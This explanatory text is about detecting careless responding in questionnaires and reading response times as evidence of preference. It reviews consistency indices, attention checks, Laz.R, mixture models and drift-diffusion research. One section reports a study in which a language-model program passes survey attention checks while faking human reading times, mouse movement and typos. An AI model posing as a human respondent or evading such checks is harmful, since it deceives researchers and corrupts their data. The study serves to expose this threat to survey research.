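For the careful client, this correlation is $-5.6/\sqrt{6.8 \times 5.2}$, or −0.94, because she tended to disagree with the opposites of statements she agreed with. The random client's answers are unrelated, so his correlation is close to zero. A related index uses pairs of similar statements, for which careful answers should have a correlation close to +1. Researchers often find both kinds of pairs by looking for questions whose answers correlate at 0.6 or above, or at −0.6 or below, across all respondents.

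The correlation can't be calculated for the straight-liner. Her answers never vary, so the formula divides by zero and the software returns a blank, which an analyst could mistake for a pass.

The last column is the inter-item standard deviation. It measures how far a person's $k$ scores stray from that person's own average:

$$\text{ISD} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_j (x_j - \bar x)^2}{k-1}}$$

Since all ten statements concern risk, a careful client's scores should be close together once the cautious statements are reversed. The random client's scores are twice as spread out. But the index would be zero for someone who clicked 3 every time, so that client would look the most consistent of all. A related index, intra-individual response variability, is calculated from the answers as given, and a low spread usually counts as suspicious. It flags straight-liners, including the one in the table, but misses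 people who alternate between 5 and 1.

### Comparing scales and comparing people

Even-odd consistency checks whether a person's answers agree with each other on a questionnaire that measures several things. For each scale (risk tolerance, patience, confidence with money and so on), the analyst averages the person's answers to the odd-numbered and even-numbered questions separately. The two averages should rise and fall together from one scale to the next, and the index is their correlation. Someone who clicks at random gets averages that don't match, but someone who gives the same answer throughout can pass as consistent.

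The odd-even correlation needs at least three scales. The ten statements above form only one scale, which gives a single pair of numbers, too few to calculate a correlation. Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024) get better results in *Careless responding detection revisited* by splitting each scale at random many times instead of using one odd-even split.

Mahalanobis distance compares a person with everyone else. It takes the person's answers $x$, the average answers $\mu$ and a matrix $S$ that records how much the answers vary and which ones go together:

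$$D^2 = (x-\mu)^{\top} S^{-1} (x-\mu)$$

Suppose answers to two questions about risk correlate at 0.8. A client who is one standard deviation above average on both has a $D^2$ of 1.1. If she is one standard deviation above average on the first and one below on the second, her $D^2$ is 10, because that combination is rare even though neither answer is extreme.

The index has trouble detecting people who click near the middle of the scale, because their answers look normal. Biemann and colleagues found that it did not flag a personality test with 4 for every answer. It also flags honest people whose answers are unusual, and if most of the comparison group is careless, it can flag the careful people.

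### Attention checks

Researchers can also include a question with only one acceptable answer. An instructed-response item is an instruction to choose a particular answer, such as "Answer with 'Disagree' for this item". A bogus item is a statement nobody should agree with, such as "I have never used a computer".

With five options, someone who clicks at random passes one instructed-response item 20% of the time and three of them 0.8% of the time. Straight-liners pass whenever the instruction matches the answer they always give. Some people also look out for the checks. Biemann and colleagues paid 465 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to complete a long and deliberately tedious survey. Several clicked the same answer or a simple pattern throughout, except on the three instructed-response items, which they got right. They kept to the pattern on the bogus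 items, including the one about never having used a computer.

Attention checks also flag some careful people. Ulitzsch and colleagues cite *I'm paid biweekly, just not by leprechauns* (Curran and Hauser, 2019), in which some people gave the "wrong" answer even after reading the item aloud. In another experiment, researchers put an item such as "Please select Moderately Inaccurate for this item" on every page of a personality test for students. These items flagged so many motivated students that the researchers dropped the items from the analysis. They suspected that some students had mistaken them for questions about their personality.

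Participants also often find these items insulting, especially when they have volunteered, according to Biemann and colleagues. Someone about to hand over their savings may be even more offended if asked whether they have ever brushed their teeth.

### Switching back in a lottery list

In Holt and Laury's lottery list, someone with a steady attitude to risk switches only once from the safe option A to the risky option B, by row 10 at the latest. A system can flag anyone who goes back from B to A, or who picks A in the last row.

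Only ten of the 1,024 ways to fill in ten rows avoid both mistakes, so the rule catches 99% of people who click at random in every row. It misses someone who clicks B ten times without reading, since a person who loves risk would do the same.

The rule also misses some brief lapses. A client might intend to make four safe choices and then switch. If she clicks the wrong option in row 4 or row 5, the list still has only one switch, a row too early or too late. A wrong click in any of the other eight rows makes her switch back, and the rule flags the whole list even though the other nine answers were fine. People who find A and B about equally good over several rows can also switch back without being careless.

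### Predicting the next answer from the last one

Most of these indices detect zigzag patterns poorly. Biemann and colleagues designed Laz.R (short for "lazy respondents") to catch them. It measures how well each answer predicts the next, using a Markov chain, a model in which the next step depends only on the current one.

The software counts how often answer $j$ comes straight after answer $i$, which gives $n_{ij}$. Dividing by $n_i$, the number of times that anything follows $i$, gives the probability of that step. Laz.R is the average of these probabilities over all the steps the person took in $N$ questions:

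$$\text{Laz.R} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{n_{ij}^2}{n_i}$$

A straight-liner who answers 4 to every question scores 1, because a 4 always follows a 4. Careful people score much lower on a long questionnaire, because their answer to one question is a poor predictor of their answer to the next.

The index is unreliable on a short questionnaire because most answers appear only once or twice, so whatever follows them looks predictable. The careful client in the table scores 0.56, while the random one scores 0.67, the same as someone who clicks in a zigzag (1-2-3-4-5-4-3-2-1-2). Over 50 questions, the zigzag still scores 0.63, but a random clicker averages about 0.28. Biemann and colleagues recommend using at least 20 questions.

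They tested Laz.R against six other indices on personality data from 874,434 people. It was the only one to flag all the straight-line and zigzag answer patterns they tried, but it couldn't detect random clicking, so they advise pairing it with an index that can. They set the cutoff by sorting everyone's scores from high to low and finding the bend where the curve stops falling steeply. This flagged 6.4% of people in the personality data and 18.3% in the tedious survey.

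In the tedious survey, careless people with strong patterns almost always used the "agree" end of the scale, producing runs such as 5-5-5-5 or 4-5-4-5. In the personality data, people who never changed their answer most often chose the middle option. Careless clicks therefore aren't always spread evenly over the options. Careless people will look bolder than if they had clicked at random if a risk form puts the boldest answers where they tend to click.

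### Estimating a probability instead of setting a cutoff

A cutoff treats someone who averages 1.9 seconds per question as careless and someone who averages 2.1 as careful. A mixture model gives each person a probability of being careless instead. It assumes that the data come from two kinds of behaviour and works out how likely a person's answers would be under each. If $\pi$ is the share of careless users, and $p_C$ and $p_A$ are the probabilities of the observed answers and times from a careless and an attentive user, then

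$$P(\text{careless}) = \frac{\pi\, p_C}{\pi\, p_C + (1-\pi)\, p_A}$$

Such a model can use answers alone, but Ulitzsch and colleagues combine them with timing, screen by screen. In their model, an attentive person's answers depend on the trait the questions measure. The time $t$ that person takes over a question follows

$$\ln t \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\beta - \tau - \gamma\,|v\eta - o|,\; \sigma_A^2\right)$$

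Here $\beta$ is how long the question usually takes and $\tau$ is how fast the person works. The part between the bars is the distance between the person's attitude, $\eta$, and the point where the question is hardest to answer, and $v$ and $o$ describe the question. People tend to answer faster when that distance is large, and $\gamma$ measures how much faster.

In the model, a careless person's answers don't depend on the trait. Each option has a fixed probability of being clicked, whatever the question, and response times come from a single distribution with a shorter typical time. The model can detect random clicking, straight-lining or zigzagging without anyone specifying the pattern in advance, but it can't distinguish between them.

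As an invented example, suppose 10% of users are careless, and a two-second answer is 4.5 times as likely from a careless user as from an attentive one. One such answer raises the probability that the user is careless from 10% to about 33%. Five on the same screen raise it above 99%, assuming that people don't switch between attention and carelessness partway through a screen.

That conclusion is only safe if the model can estimate the person's normal speed from other screens. Ulitzsch and colleagues illustrate their model with the background questionnaire from PISA, the international study of school students, and that questionnaire has many screens. On a sign-up form with one screen, the model can barely distinguish a fast reader from someone who isn't reading.

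On longer forms, working screen by screen lets a system keep the good answers from someone who pays attention at first and then gives up. Goldammer and colleagues mention another technique, change-point analysis, which looks for the question where the person stopped trying.

### How well do the indices work?

To measure sensitivity, researchers need to know who was careless, so they usually ask volunteers to be careless on purpose. One early project, with 725 undergraduates, combined an experiment with an ordinary survey. Its researchers recommended response time, opposite pairs and even-odd consistency, which all had high specificity but only moderate sensitivity.

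Ulitzsch and colleagues describe how Meade and Craig (2012) used a statistical model to sort respondents into two groups, according to whether their answers fitted together as the questionnaire's design predicted. Completion time was a good predictor of a respondent's group. But Meade and Craig argued against relying on time alone, because a slow answer may be careful or careless.

The most disputed result concerns straight-lining, or giving the same answer many times in a row. In a 2020 experiment, Goldammer and colleagues found that the longest run of identical answers and the spread of answers were ineffective at detecting carelessness. Denison and Wiernik (2022), in *Careless Response Processes are Heterogeneous*, objected that the experiment's instructions were unlikely to produce the long runs of identical answers that careless people sometimes give. Some participants had to choose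 the opposite of their true answer, which requires reading the question. Others alternated between pages where they answered honestly and pages where they could click anything. Denison and Wiernik suggested instead asking people to finish as fast as possible while still appearing careful.

Goldammer and colleagues used almost exactly that instruction in their 2024 experiments. In the first, 357 Swiss conscripts watched a five-minute video of a man presenting himself as a candidate for promotion, then rated his personality on 60 questions. One group answered carefully, a second was careless on the last third of the questions, and a third was careless on all of them. Both careless groups had to finish quickly without getting caught.

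The table shows how well some of the indices separated careless conscripts from careful ones. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen careless conscript looks more careless on that index than a randomly chosen careful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Index | Careless on the last third | Careless throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Even-odd consistency, repeated random splits | 0.86 | 0.88 |
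| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Similar pairs | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Opposite pairs | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Time per question | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Three bogus items | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Longest run | No better than chance | 0.64 |
| Spread of answers as given | No better than chance | 0.62 |

The longest run of identical answers was again a poor index of carelessness, but this doesn't settle whether the index is useful. As Goldammer and colleagues acknowledge, giving the same answer repeatedly (straight-lining) is easy to spot, and these participants were trying not to get caught. Someone signing up for a travel app has no reason to hide carelessness, so straight-lining may be more common there and the index more useful.

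Combining indices improved detection. With the cutoff set so that 5% of careful conscripts would be flagged, all the effective indices together detected 69% of the partly careless and 73% of the fully careless, compared with 35% and 47% for the three bogus items. In a later experiment with 481 online workers, the combination detected everyone who was careless throughout while flagging 1% of careful answers. It detected 38% of those who were careless on the last third, about the same as eight instructed-response items.

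A firm probably won't match the best of these figures. Goldammer and colleagues seem to have tuned each combination on the same people they tested it on, which makes it look better than it would on new people. People who have been told to be careless may also behave differently from people who don't want to make an effort. Biemann and colleagues told 219 of their 465 workers to answer without effort, and the instruction made little difference to how they answered.

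Computer simulations avoid having to get volunteers to act careless, but Goldammer and colleagues warn that they can overestimate how well detection works, because real carelessness is harder to detect than random numbers. *Methods of Detecting Insufficient Effort Responding* shows that the choice of detection index can also affect research results, such as how well a test score predicts an outcome.

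### How common is carelessness?

Published rates of careless answering vary widely. Biemann and colleagues cite studies that found 3.5%, 10.6% and more than 50%, depending partly on how the researchers measured carelessness. *Inequalities in the health survey using validation question* mentions a figure as high as 40%. The best guess in *Methods for the detection of carelessly invalid responses in survey data* is about 10%, in the middle of the 5% to 15% range that Bowling and colleagues give.

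These rates come from surveys and psychological tests, where many participants want only their payment or course credit. People choosing an investment have more reason to pay attention. But they may see the questionnaire as an obstacle to investing, so the rate for a sign-up form could be higher or lower than 10%.

### What still works on a form with ten questions?

Sign-up forms usually have five to fifteen questions, often on different subjects and with different answer options, which rules out several indices. Laz.R needs at least 20 questions, and even-odd consistency needs at least three scales. Goldammer and colleagues recommend at least eight bogus items if researchers use them at all, but if eight were added to the Chinese robo-advisor's 11 questions, they would make up nearly half the form.

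The invented questionnaire has five opposite pairs, so checking them for consistency is possible but unreliable. Goldammer and colleagues set a minimum of three pairs and advise using more. With five, about one random clicker in seven would get a correlation of −0.6 or lower by luck, and so look reasonably consistent. With 30 pairs, almost no random clickers would get a correlation that low.

Long runs of identical answers are hard to interpret on a short form. Biemann and colleagues give the example of 5-5-5-5 on four questions, which may be the person's true answers. A designer can make runs more informative by reversing the order of the options on some questions and recording the position of each click. Someone who honestly gives the same answer to every question then has to click in different positions, while someone who always clicks the top option still produces a run of identical positions.

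Mahalanobis distance works better on a short form because it compares each customer's answers with those of other customers, and a robo-advisor may have thousands of them. It flags unusual combinations of answers, such as a large income with no savings, though some of these are accurate rather than mistakes. Response time can be used on a form of any length, and the lottery list requires only ten choices.

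When a system asks only one question, response time is almost the only way to detect a careless answer, unless the system asks the question again. Suppose the travel agent AI asks users to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 at the start of the form and again at the end, and flags anyone whose answers differ by three points or more. Of the 121 possible pairs of answers, 72 differ by that much, so the check would catch about 60% of users who click at random. It would miss anyone who clicked 5 both times without reading.

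### Most flags can be right and many still wrong

Suppose also that 5% of careful users change their answer by three points or more, which makes the specificity 95%. If 100 of 1,000 users are careless and all of them click at random, the check flags 60 of them. It also flags 45 of the 900 careful users. So 45 of the 105 flagged users, or 43%, are actually careful.

In general, if a share $p$ of users are careless, the share of flags that are correct is

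$$\frac{p \times \text{sensitivity}}{p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p)(1-\text{specificity})}$$

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on $p$, the share of users who are careless, which the firm doesn't know. If 5% of users are careless, only 39% of the flags are correct. If 15% are careless, 68% of the flags are correct.

The effect of adding a second index depends on how the two are combined. Suppose the second has the same sensitivity and specificity as the first and makes its mistakes independently. Flagging users who fail either check would catch 84 of the 100 careless users but also wrongly flag about 88 careful ones. Flagging only those who fail both would wrongly flag about two careful users but catch only 36 careless ones. Researchers who screen with several indices in a row therefore set each cutoff to catch only extreme cases.

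Some people are more likely than others to be wrongly flagged as careless. Timing checks flag fast readers and people who are sure of their views. Mahalanobis distance flags people with unusual finances or opinions, and attention checks flag people who read the items in a way the researcher didn't expect. Ulitzsch and colleagues cite evidence that real carelessness is related to education as well as personality, so even a perfect check would flag some groups more often than others.

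### When an AI fills in the form

All these methods assume that people who don't read the questions will leave traces in their answers, which no longer holds if a language model reads and answers the questions for them. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that completes online surveys by itself. It gives a language model an invented age, income, education and other traits, shows it each question and keeps a record of its earlier answers. It then enters each reply with realistic reading times, mouse movements and typing errors.

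Westwood ran the program through 20 attention checks 300 times each, and it failed 10 of the 6,000 trials. It also handled reverse-worded questions correctly, so checks that compare answers to oppositely worded questions would be unlikely to catch it. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, the program typed 17 every time. It used OpenAI's o4-mini, which newer models have long since surpassed.

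This shows that it is possible but doesn't show how often it happens. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, in which fewer than 1% contained text that a human probably hadn't written. At a thirteenth source, Mechanical Turk, the figure was about 16%, but those answers were so poor that the researchers suspected they came from old-fashioned scripted bots. Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, funded the study and supplied the detection tool. Westwood objects that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't given them access to the tool.

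Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) also argue that warnings about AI contamination are exaggerated. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. People do use AI for parts of surveys, though. In research reported by Stanford Graduate School of Business, nearly a third of participants recruited through Prolific said they had used language models in some of their survey work. That is compatible with the figure of less than 1%, since someone can use a chatbot to polish an occasional written answer without having it complete whole surveys.

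A robo-advisor has less reason to worry about fraud than about clients who tell an AI assistant to fill in the form. The assistant's answers will probably be consistent and unhurried, but their accuracy depends on what it knows about the client. Westwood's program had only a demographic profile, so it gave answers typical of that profile. It reported owning a home in 94% of cases when its invented age was over 65, and never when it was under 30. An assistant that knows only a client's age and income might describe the risk attitude of an average person of that age and income, and no index would flag it. One that has seen years of the client's decisions might give better answers than the client would in a hurry.

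## Is a fast answer a hasty one?

Suppose the travel agent AI shows a user two itineraries, one with a long layover and one with a short one, and she picks the short layover in under a second. A survey researcher might flag her as careless, because hardly anyone can read two itineraries that fast. A psychologist who studies decisions might conclude that she hates layovers, because people tend to choose quickly when they like one option much more than the other, and slowly when they are torn.

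A fast answer can be read as careless or as confident, and the two readings differ most for the fastest answers. A system that assumes carelessness discards some of its clearest evidence about what users want, while one that assumes confidence can record a click made without reading the question as the user's strongest preference.

### How a preference produces a choice and a time

The drift-diffusion model is the usual explanation for why strong preferences lead to fast choices. It describes a choice between two options as a build-up of evidence.

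The user first takes in the question, which uses up some time regardless of what she prefers. Evidence then starts at zero and moves up or down. It drifts towards the option she values more, at a rate $v$ equal to the difference in value between the two. It also wobbles at random, perhaps because she thinks about the price one moment and the arrival time the next. After $\tau$ units of time, the evidence is

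$$E(\tau) = v\tau + B(\tau)$$

where $B(\tau)$ is random noise with a mean of zero and a variance of $\tau$. When the evidence reaches an upper boundary, she picks one option. If it reaches a lower boundary first, she picks the other. A large $v$ carries the evidence to the correct boundary quickly. When $v$ is small, the noise does most of the work, so she takes longer and more often ends up with the option she likes less.

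Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, place the boundaries at plus and minus ½. The chance that she picks the option favoured by the drift, and her average decision time, are then

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-v}} \qquad\qquad \text{mean time} = \frac{\tanh(v/2)}{2v}$$

| Difference in value, $v$ | Picks the preferred option | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
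| 0.2 | 55% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.19 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.08 |
| 12 | More than 99.9% | 0.04 |

The times are in the model's own units and exclude reading time. Between the first two rows, the choices change a lot and the time only a little. Between the last two, the choices hardly change, but the time halves. Response times are therefore most useful when preferences are strong. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. The skips all look the same, but a customer who skips slowly may have been tempted.

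A single response time provides very little information, though. Decision times have a standard deviation of about 0.20 at $v = 0.2$ and about 0.15 at $v = 2$, while their means differ by only 0.06. A system would need around 70 answers at each value of $v$ before that difference was twice its standard error.

### Sure, hasty or careless

The model has another way to produce a fast answer. The boundaries don't have to be at ½. If they are at plus and minus $a$, the formulas become

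$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}} \qquad\qquad \text{mean time} = \frac{a\tanh(av)}{v}$$

Li and colleagues interpret the boundary $a$ as how cautious a person is when deciding. Someone with a high boundary waits for more evidence, which makes her slower and more consistent. A low boundary describes haste fairly well, because a hasty user has read the question and has a preference but acts on the first bit of evidence that comes to mind.

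| User | $v$ | $a$ | Mean decision time | Picks the preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 8.7 | ½ | 0.06 | More than 99.9% |
| Hasty | 2 | ¼ | 0.06 | 73% |
| Careless | None | None | Anything, often very short | 50% |

Sure users and hasty users answer equally fast, but they differ in whether they would make the same choice again. The model does not describe careless users, because they never begin to accumulate evidence about the options. A careless user who clicks at random picks each of the two options half the time.

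### Learning from clicks and seconds

AI developers became interested in response times because a click between two options shows which one a person prefers but not by how much. Li and colleagues use a shortcut that follows from the formulas above. If a choice counts as +1 for one option and −1 for the other, then

$$\frac{v}{a} = \frac{\text{average choice}}{\text{average decision time}}$$

They combined these ratios across many pairs of options to work out how much a person values each feature. They then tested whether, in a fixed amount of the person's time, this method finds their favourite option more reliably than using choices alone.

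Li and colleagues tested the methods on simulated answers. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to each person in three sets of real choices with response times, then had the fitted model answer new questions. In one set, 31 people compared each of 17 snacks with the same reference snack, ten times per snack. In another, 42 people made between 60 and 200 choices between food gambles, each of which gave one of two foods at random. The method that used response times beat the methods that didn't on all three sets. But because the answers came from the fitted model, the simulated people behaved exactly as the method assumes and never stopped paying attention.

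Haste distorts the ratio. The hasty user in the table has a $v$ of 2, so her ratio would be 4 at the usual boundary of ½. Her boundary is ¼, which raises the ratio to 8 and makes her appear to care twice as much. If she hurries through every question, all her preferences look twice as strong but stay in the same order, and Li and colleagues need only the order. If she hurries through only the last few, whatever those questions were about will seem more important to her than it is.

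Careless clicks are worse when the system has few answers. Suppose someone barely prefers one of two itineraries. He chooses between them ten times, picks his favourite six times and the other four, and takes 2.5 units of time in total. His ratio is (6 − 4)/2.5, or 0.8. An eleventh click, made at random in 0.01 units, moves it to about 1.2 or 0.4. If the careless click is the only answer the system has, the ratio is 100 or −100.

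### Three ways to use noisier times

Most systems that learn from human ratings ask each question once, so they can't average over repeated answers. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, deal with this by first making a rough estimate of preferences from choices alone, $\tilde r$, and an estimate of how long people usually take over each comparison, $t$. They then look for the preferences $r$ that minimize

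$$\big(Y - (T - t)\,\tilde r - r\,t\big)^2$$

averaged over all the answers, where $Y$ is the choice (+1 or −1) and $T$ is the time the person actually took. The point of this formula is that mistakes in the estimated usual times mostly cancel out. In the simplest case, halving those mistakes cuts the error they cause in the preferences to about a quarter.

The formula also does something useful with careless clicks. Taken alone, one answer suggests a preference of

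$$r = \tilde r + \frac{Y - T\tilde r}{t}$$

The measured time $T$ is no longer in the denominator, so if $t$ is 0.5, a click that took almost no time moves the suggested preference by 2 instead of 100. Very long times are now the bigger problem. If $\tilde r$ is 1 and the user makes coffee for 20 units of time before picking the option he likes, the suggested preference is −37, a strong preference for the other option. Sawarni and colleagues also analyze a version that caps long times, which would limit this error.

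They tested the method on simulated people and on a dataset of about 500,000 AI-generated images. In one simulation with 2,000 comparisons, it cut the mean squared error from 13.1 to 9.3 when people decided on little evidence, and from 20.2 to 10.1 when they waited for a lot. In the image test, an existing scoring model supplied the "true" preferences, and a simulation produced both the choices and the times. The method also assumes that everyone has the same preferences once the data describing each comparison are taken into account, so a personalized system would need those data to include something about the user.

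Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, make weaker assumptions. They don't use the number of seconds at all, only the order. For each annotator (a person paid to compare AI replies), the software sorts the comparisons from fastest to slowest. It then trains a model to predict preferences whose strengths follow the same order. If the model gives comparison $j$ a strength of $s_j$, the chance that $j$ comes first in the list is

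$$\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

and the same rule picks the second from those that remain, and so on. Training adjusts the strengths to make the observed order as likely as possible. An extra entry with a strength fixed at zero goes at the bottom of every list, which pushes the model to predict the right choice as well as the right order.

One method never compares a slow reader's response times with a fast reader's. In simulations where groups worked at different speeds, it matched the accuracy of ordinary training with 61% to 83% of the data. Another method, which converted seconds directly into strengths of preference without allowing for differences in speed, did worse than training that ignored time.

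A careless click still goes to the top of its annotator's list, so the model learns to treat it as one of that person's strongest preferences. But it can't rank higher than first, even if it took a tenth of a second rather than a full second.

Kaufmann and colleagues also tried real response times, from 227 crowdworkers who compared AI replies for a dataset called MultiPref, but the times didn't help. One likely reason is that the workers also had to rate the strength of their preference, score several qualities and justify their choices, all of which added to the recorded time. Agreement between workers was a better sign of how strong a preference was. Each comparison had four annotations, and ranking comparisons by how much these agreed raised the score on a separate test of preference models by 3 percentage points. Using the workers' own ratings of whether their preference was slight or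 clear raised it by only 0.6 points, which could be chance.

Agreement between annotators is of little use when a system is learning one user's preferences, because a user with unusual tastes will disagree with the others even when she is sure of her answers.

The best evidence from real response times comes from Sun and colleagues, who reused the food gambles of the 42 people above. They trained a small language model, GPT-2, to predict a person's next choice from a few of their previous ones, then tested it on people left out of the training.

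| Examples from the new person | Accuracy with choices only | Accuracy with choices and times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58% | 61% |
| 8 | 63% | 67% |
| 16 | 63% | 71% |

With choices alone, going from 8 to 16 examples barely helped. To explain this, Sun and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of the model, choices alone can leave an error for some new people no matter how many examples the model is given. Adding response times removes the error, provided the system can average over several people who share preferences.

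These people chose food in a laboratory while eye-tracking equipment recorded where they looked. That makes the study a good test of whether response times contain information about preferences, but a poor guide to what happens when users click through a sign-up form. Li and colleagues warn that response times may be unreliable in online crowdwork, where people's attention varies, and suggest using eye tracking to filter out bad answers, though a travel app is unlikely to do that.

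### Telling the cases apart

An app can at least rule out answers that came too fast for anyone to have read the question. Li and colleagues excluded snack choices made in under a fifth of a second, along with extremely slow ones, which removed at most three of each person's 170 choices. A fifth of a second may be a reasonable minimum for recognizing a snack, but it is far too short for reading a question about losing 40% of your savings, and even more so for reading two chatbot replies. The minimum has to rise with the length of the text, and it only excludes answers from people who couldn't have read the text in time.

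Comparing an answer with the user's own usual speed helps show whether it was hasty. In the food gambles, the estimated time people spent on everything other than deciding ranged from 0.2 to 1.9 seconds, and the boundary $a$, which reflects caution, ranged from 0.7 to 2.5. With differences that large, a single cutoff for everyone would mostly sort people by how fast they read and how cautious they are. A two-second answer is normal for some users but a sudden change for someone who usually takes six seconds.

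A user who suddenly starts answering faster may have lost interest, or she may have reached a question she feels strongly about. The content of her answer helps distinguish the two. If she has paid extra to avoid layovers on every past trip and rejects a long layover in a second, she is probably sure, but if she accepts one that quickly, the system has reason to doubt her answer.

Without a history of past choices, the system can repeat the comparison with different itineraries that involve the same trade-off. If it does this ten times, the sure user almost always makes the same choice at least nine times. The hasty user in the table does so about 20% of the time, and someone who clicks at random about 2% of the time. The system should also vary which side of the screen each option is on, because otherwise a user who always clicks on the left will look perfectly sure.

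Ten comparisons are a lot to ask of someone buying a plane ticket, and the drift-diffusion model described here applies only to choices between two options. It doesn't directly cover the travel agent AI's question about risk, which users answer on a scale from 0 to 10. A user who quickly answers 9 may have a firm opinion or may have picked 9 because it was near the "continue" button.

### Do people take more risks in a hurry?

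If haste always pushed answers in the same direction, a system could correct for it. For example, if hurried people overstated their tolerance for risk by one point, the system could subtract a point. Economists have tested whether haste pushes answers in one direction by giving people very little time to choose between gambles.

Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2011), in *Tempus Fugit*, gave 176 students in Amsterdam either 4 seconds or a minute for each choice. The students with a minute typically took about 6 seconds, and those with 4 seconds took a little over 2.

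When all the outcomes were gains, such as a sure €10 or a 50% chance of €20, the time limit made no difference. Students picked the safe option about 74% of the time without pressure and 72% with it. When all the outcomes were losses, the limit raised the share of safe choices from 47% to 60%. The published version, *Tempus fugit* (2013), reports two experiments with the same pattern.

Under time pressure, students gambled less in some choices that mixed gains and losses, and more in others. In one choice, they could take a certain gain of either €2 or €4, or a gamble with a 75% chance of winning €8 and a 25% chance of losing €6. The gamble is worth more on average, but time pressure made students avoid gambles like it more often. In another, one option always lost either €5 or €14, and the other had an 80% chance of losing €14 and a 20% chance of winning €4. The second option is worse on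 average, but time pressure made students choose gambles like it more often.

Kocher and colleagues suggest that hurried people follow a simple rule: choose the option most likely to avoid a loss. People following that rule would reject the gamble in the first case and accept it in the second. So the same person, under the same time pressure, can look more cautious or more reckless depending on the options.

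*The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking* (Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) reports a larger set of experiments with about 1,700 people in Sweden, the United States and Austria. One group had at most 7 seconds per choice, and another had to wait 7 or 20 seconds before answering. For losses, the hurried group gambled more, which is the opposite of what Kocher and colleagues found.

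Part of the explanation is that Kocher and colleagues compared hurried people with people who could take as long as they liked, while Kirchler and colleagues mostly compared them with people who had to wait. Only the last of Kirchler and colleagues' experiments, with 606 students in Innsbruck, included a group with no time constraint. The table shows how often people gambled.

| Experiment | Group | Gambled for gains | Gambled for losses |
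|---|---|---|---|
| Kocher and colleagues | 4-second limit | 28% | 40% |
| Kocher and colleagues | Practically no limit | 26% | 53% |
| Kirchler and colleagues, all four experiments | 7-second limit | 61% | 53% |
| Kirchler and colleagues, all four experiments | Forced to wait | 67% | 46% |
| Kirchler and colleagues, Innsbruck only | 7-second limit | 60% | 45% |
| Kirchler and colleagues, Innsbruck only | No constraint | 64% | 45% |
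| Kirchler and colleagues, Innsbruck only | Forced to wait | 59% | 40% |

In Innsbruck, the time limit had no effect on gambling over losses, but the forced wait made people gamble less than they would have without it. For gains, both the hurried and the waiting groups gambled slightly less than people with no constraint. The remaining disagreement about losses may come from the stricter 4-second limit, the different gambles or the smaller samples in Amsterdam.

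Some of these shifts could also be noise. Careless or confused answers pull the share of gambles towards 50%, and the time limit moved gambling over gains in that direction in the combined results. Kirchler and colleagues therefore estimated noise and risk attitude separately. Noise was clearly higher under time pressure, but risk attitude still differed, especially for losses. Noise also can't explain the shift in Amsterdam, where gambling over losses moved away from 50%.

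The increase in noise is the most dependable result in these experiments. In Kirchler and colleagues' experiments, between 17% and 29% of the hurried people switched back and forth between the safe option and the gamble, compared with 3% to 15% of those who waited. Kocher and colleagues gave students a seven-row version of Holt and Laury's lottery list, allowing 30 seconds for those under time pressure and 150 seconds for the others. Of the ten students who finished the list but switched inconsistently, nine were under time pressure.

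A system therefore can't correct a hasty answer about risk by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, but it can treat the answer as less certain and try to prevent the haste. Kirchler and colleagues conclude that a forced wait is an efficient way to reduce noise. A 20-second wait for each of the Chinese robo-advisor's 11 questions would add less than four minutes to the form. But a wait may also change the answer itself, as it did for losses in Innsbruck, which leaves open whether the system should give the slower answer priority. People who aren't reading the questions can also spend the wait looking at something else.

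### Why slow answers can still look worse

In ordinary data, slow answers often look worse than fast ones, even if taking time reduces noise. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2018) explain that hard choices take longer and that people also get them wrong more often. To separate the effect of time from the effect of difficulty, the researchers randomly varied how much it cost people to spend time on a decision. People who took longer because it cost them less made fewer errors.

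When one person answers several questions, her fast answers tend to be to the easy ones, where she has a clear preference. But when something makes her answer the same question faster, the answer gets worse. This distinction resolves much of the original conflict. A robo-advisor that records only the response time can't distinguish the two cases. Also recording that she was filling in the form on a phone two minutes before a sale ended would help.

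### A night to think it over

Seven or twenty seconds is still very little time to decide how to invest your savings. Researchers who study what people would pay for public services and health care have sometimes given participants a whole night to decide. In *Reliability of Stated Preferences for Cholera and Typhoid Vaccines with Time to Think in Hue, Vietnam*, Cook, Whittington and colleagues (2007) asked some people to choose between vaccines at various prices during the interview and gave others a night to think. Those given the night made fewer contradictory choices and were willing to pay less on average.

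Here the shift is clearly downward, perhaps because people had time to remember what else they needed the money for. This suggests that a shopping assistant that asks for a budget on the spot may get one that is too high. The finding doesn't show whether a night's sleep would make a robo-advisor's clients more or less willing to take risks.

### When the system learns from automatic behaviour

Many systems learn users' preferences from clicks, likes and scrolling instead of asking questions that users could take time to consider. People do much of this clicking and scrolling with hardly any thought. In *Automating Automaticity* (2023), Agan, Davenport and colleagues argue that algorithms trained on such behaviour learn people's snap reactions, including prejudices that people don't endorse. In a laboratory experiment, they found that more automatic behaviour led to more biased algorithms.

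The researchers then compared two Facebook algorithms. News Feed learns from how people react to posts, which they mostly do quickly. People You May Know learns from whom they choose as friends, which takes more thought. News Feed favoured posts from users' own group. In the United States, for example, it was less likely to show white users their Black friends' posts. They found no detectable bias of this kind in People You May Know. The two algorithms differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't prove that haste caused the difference.

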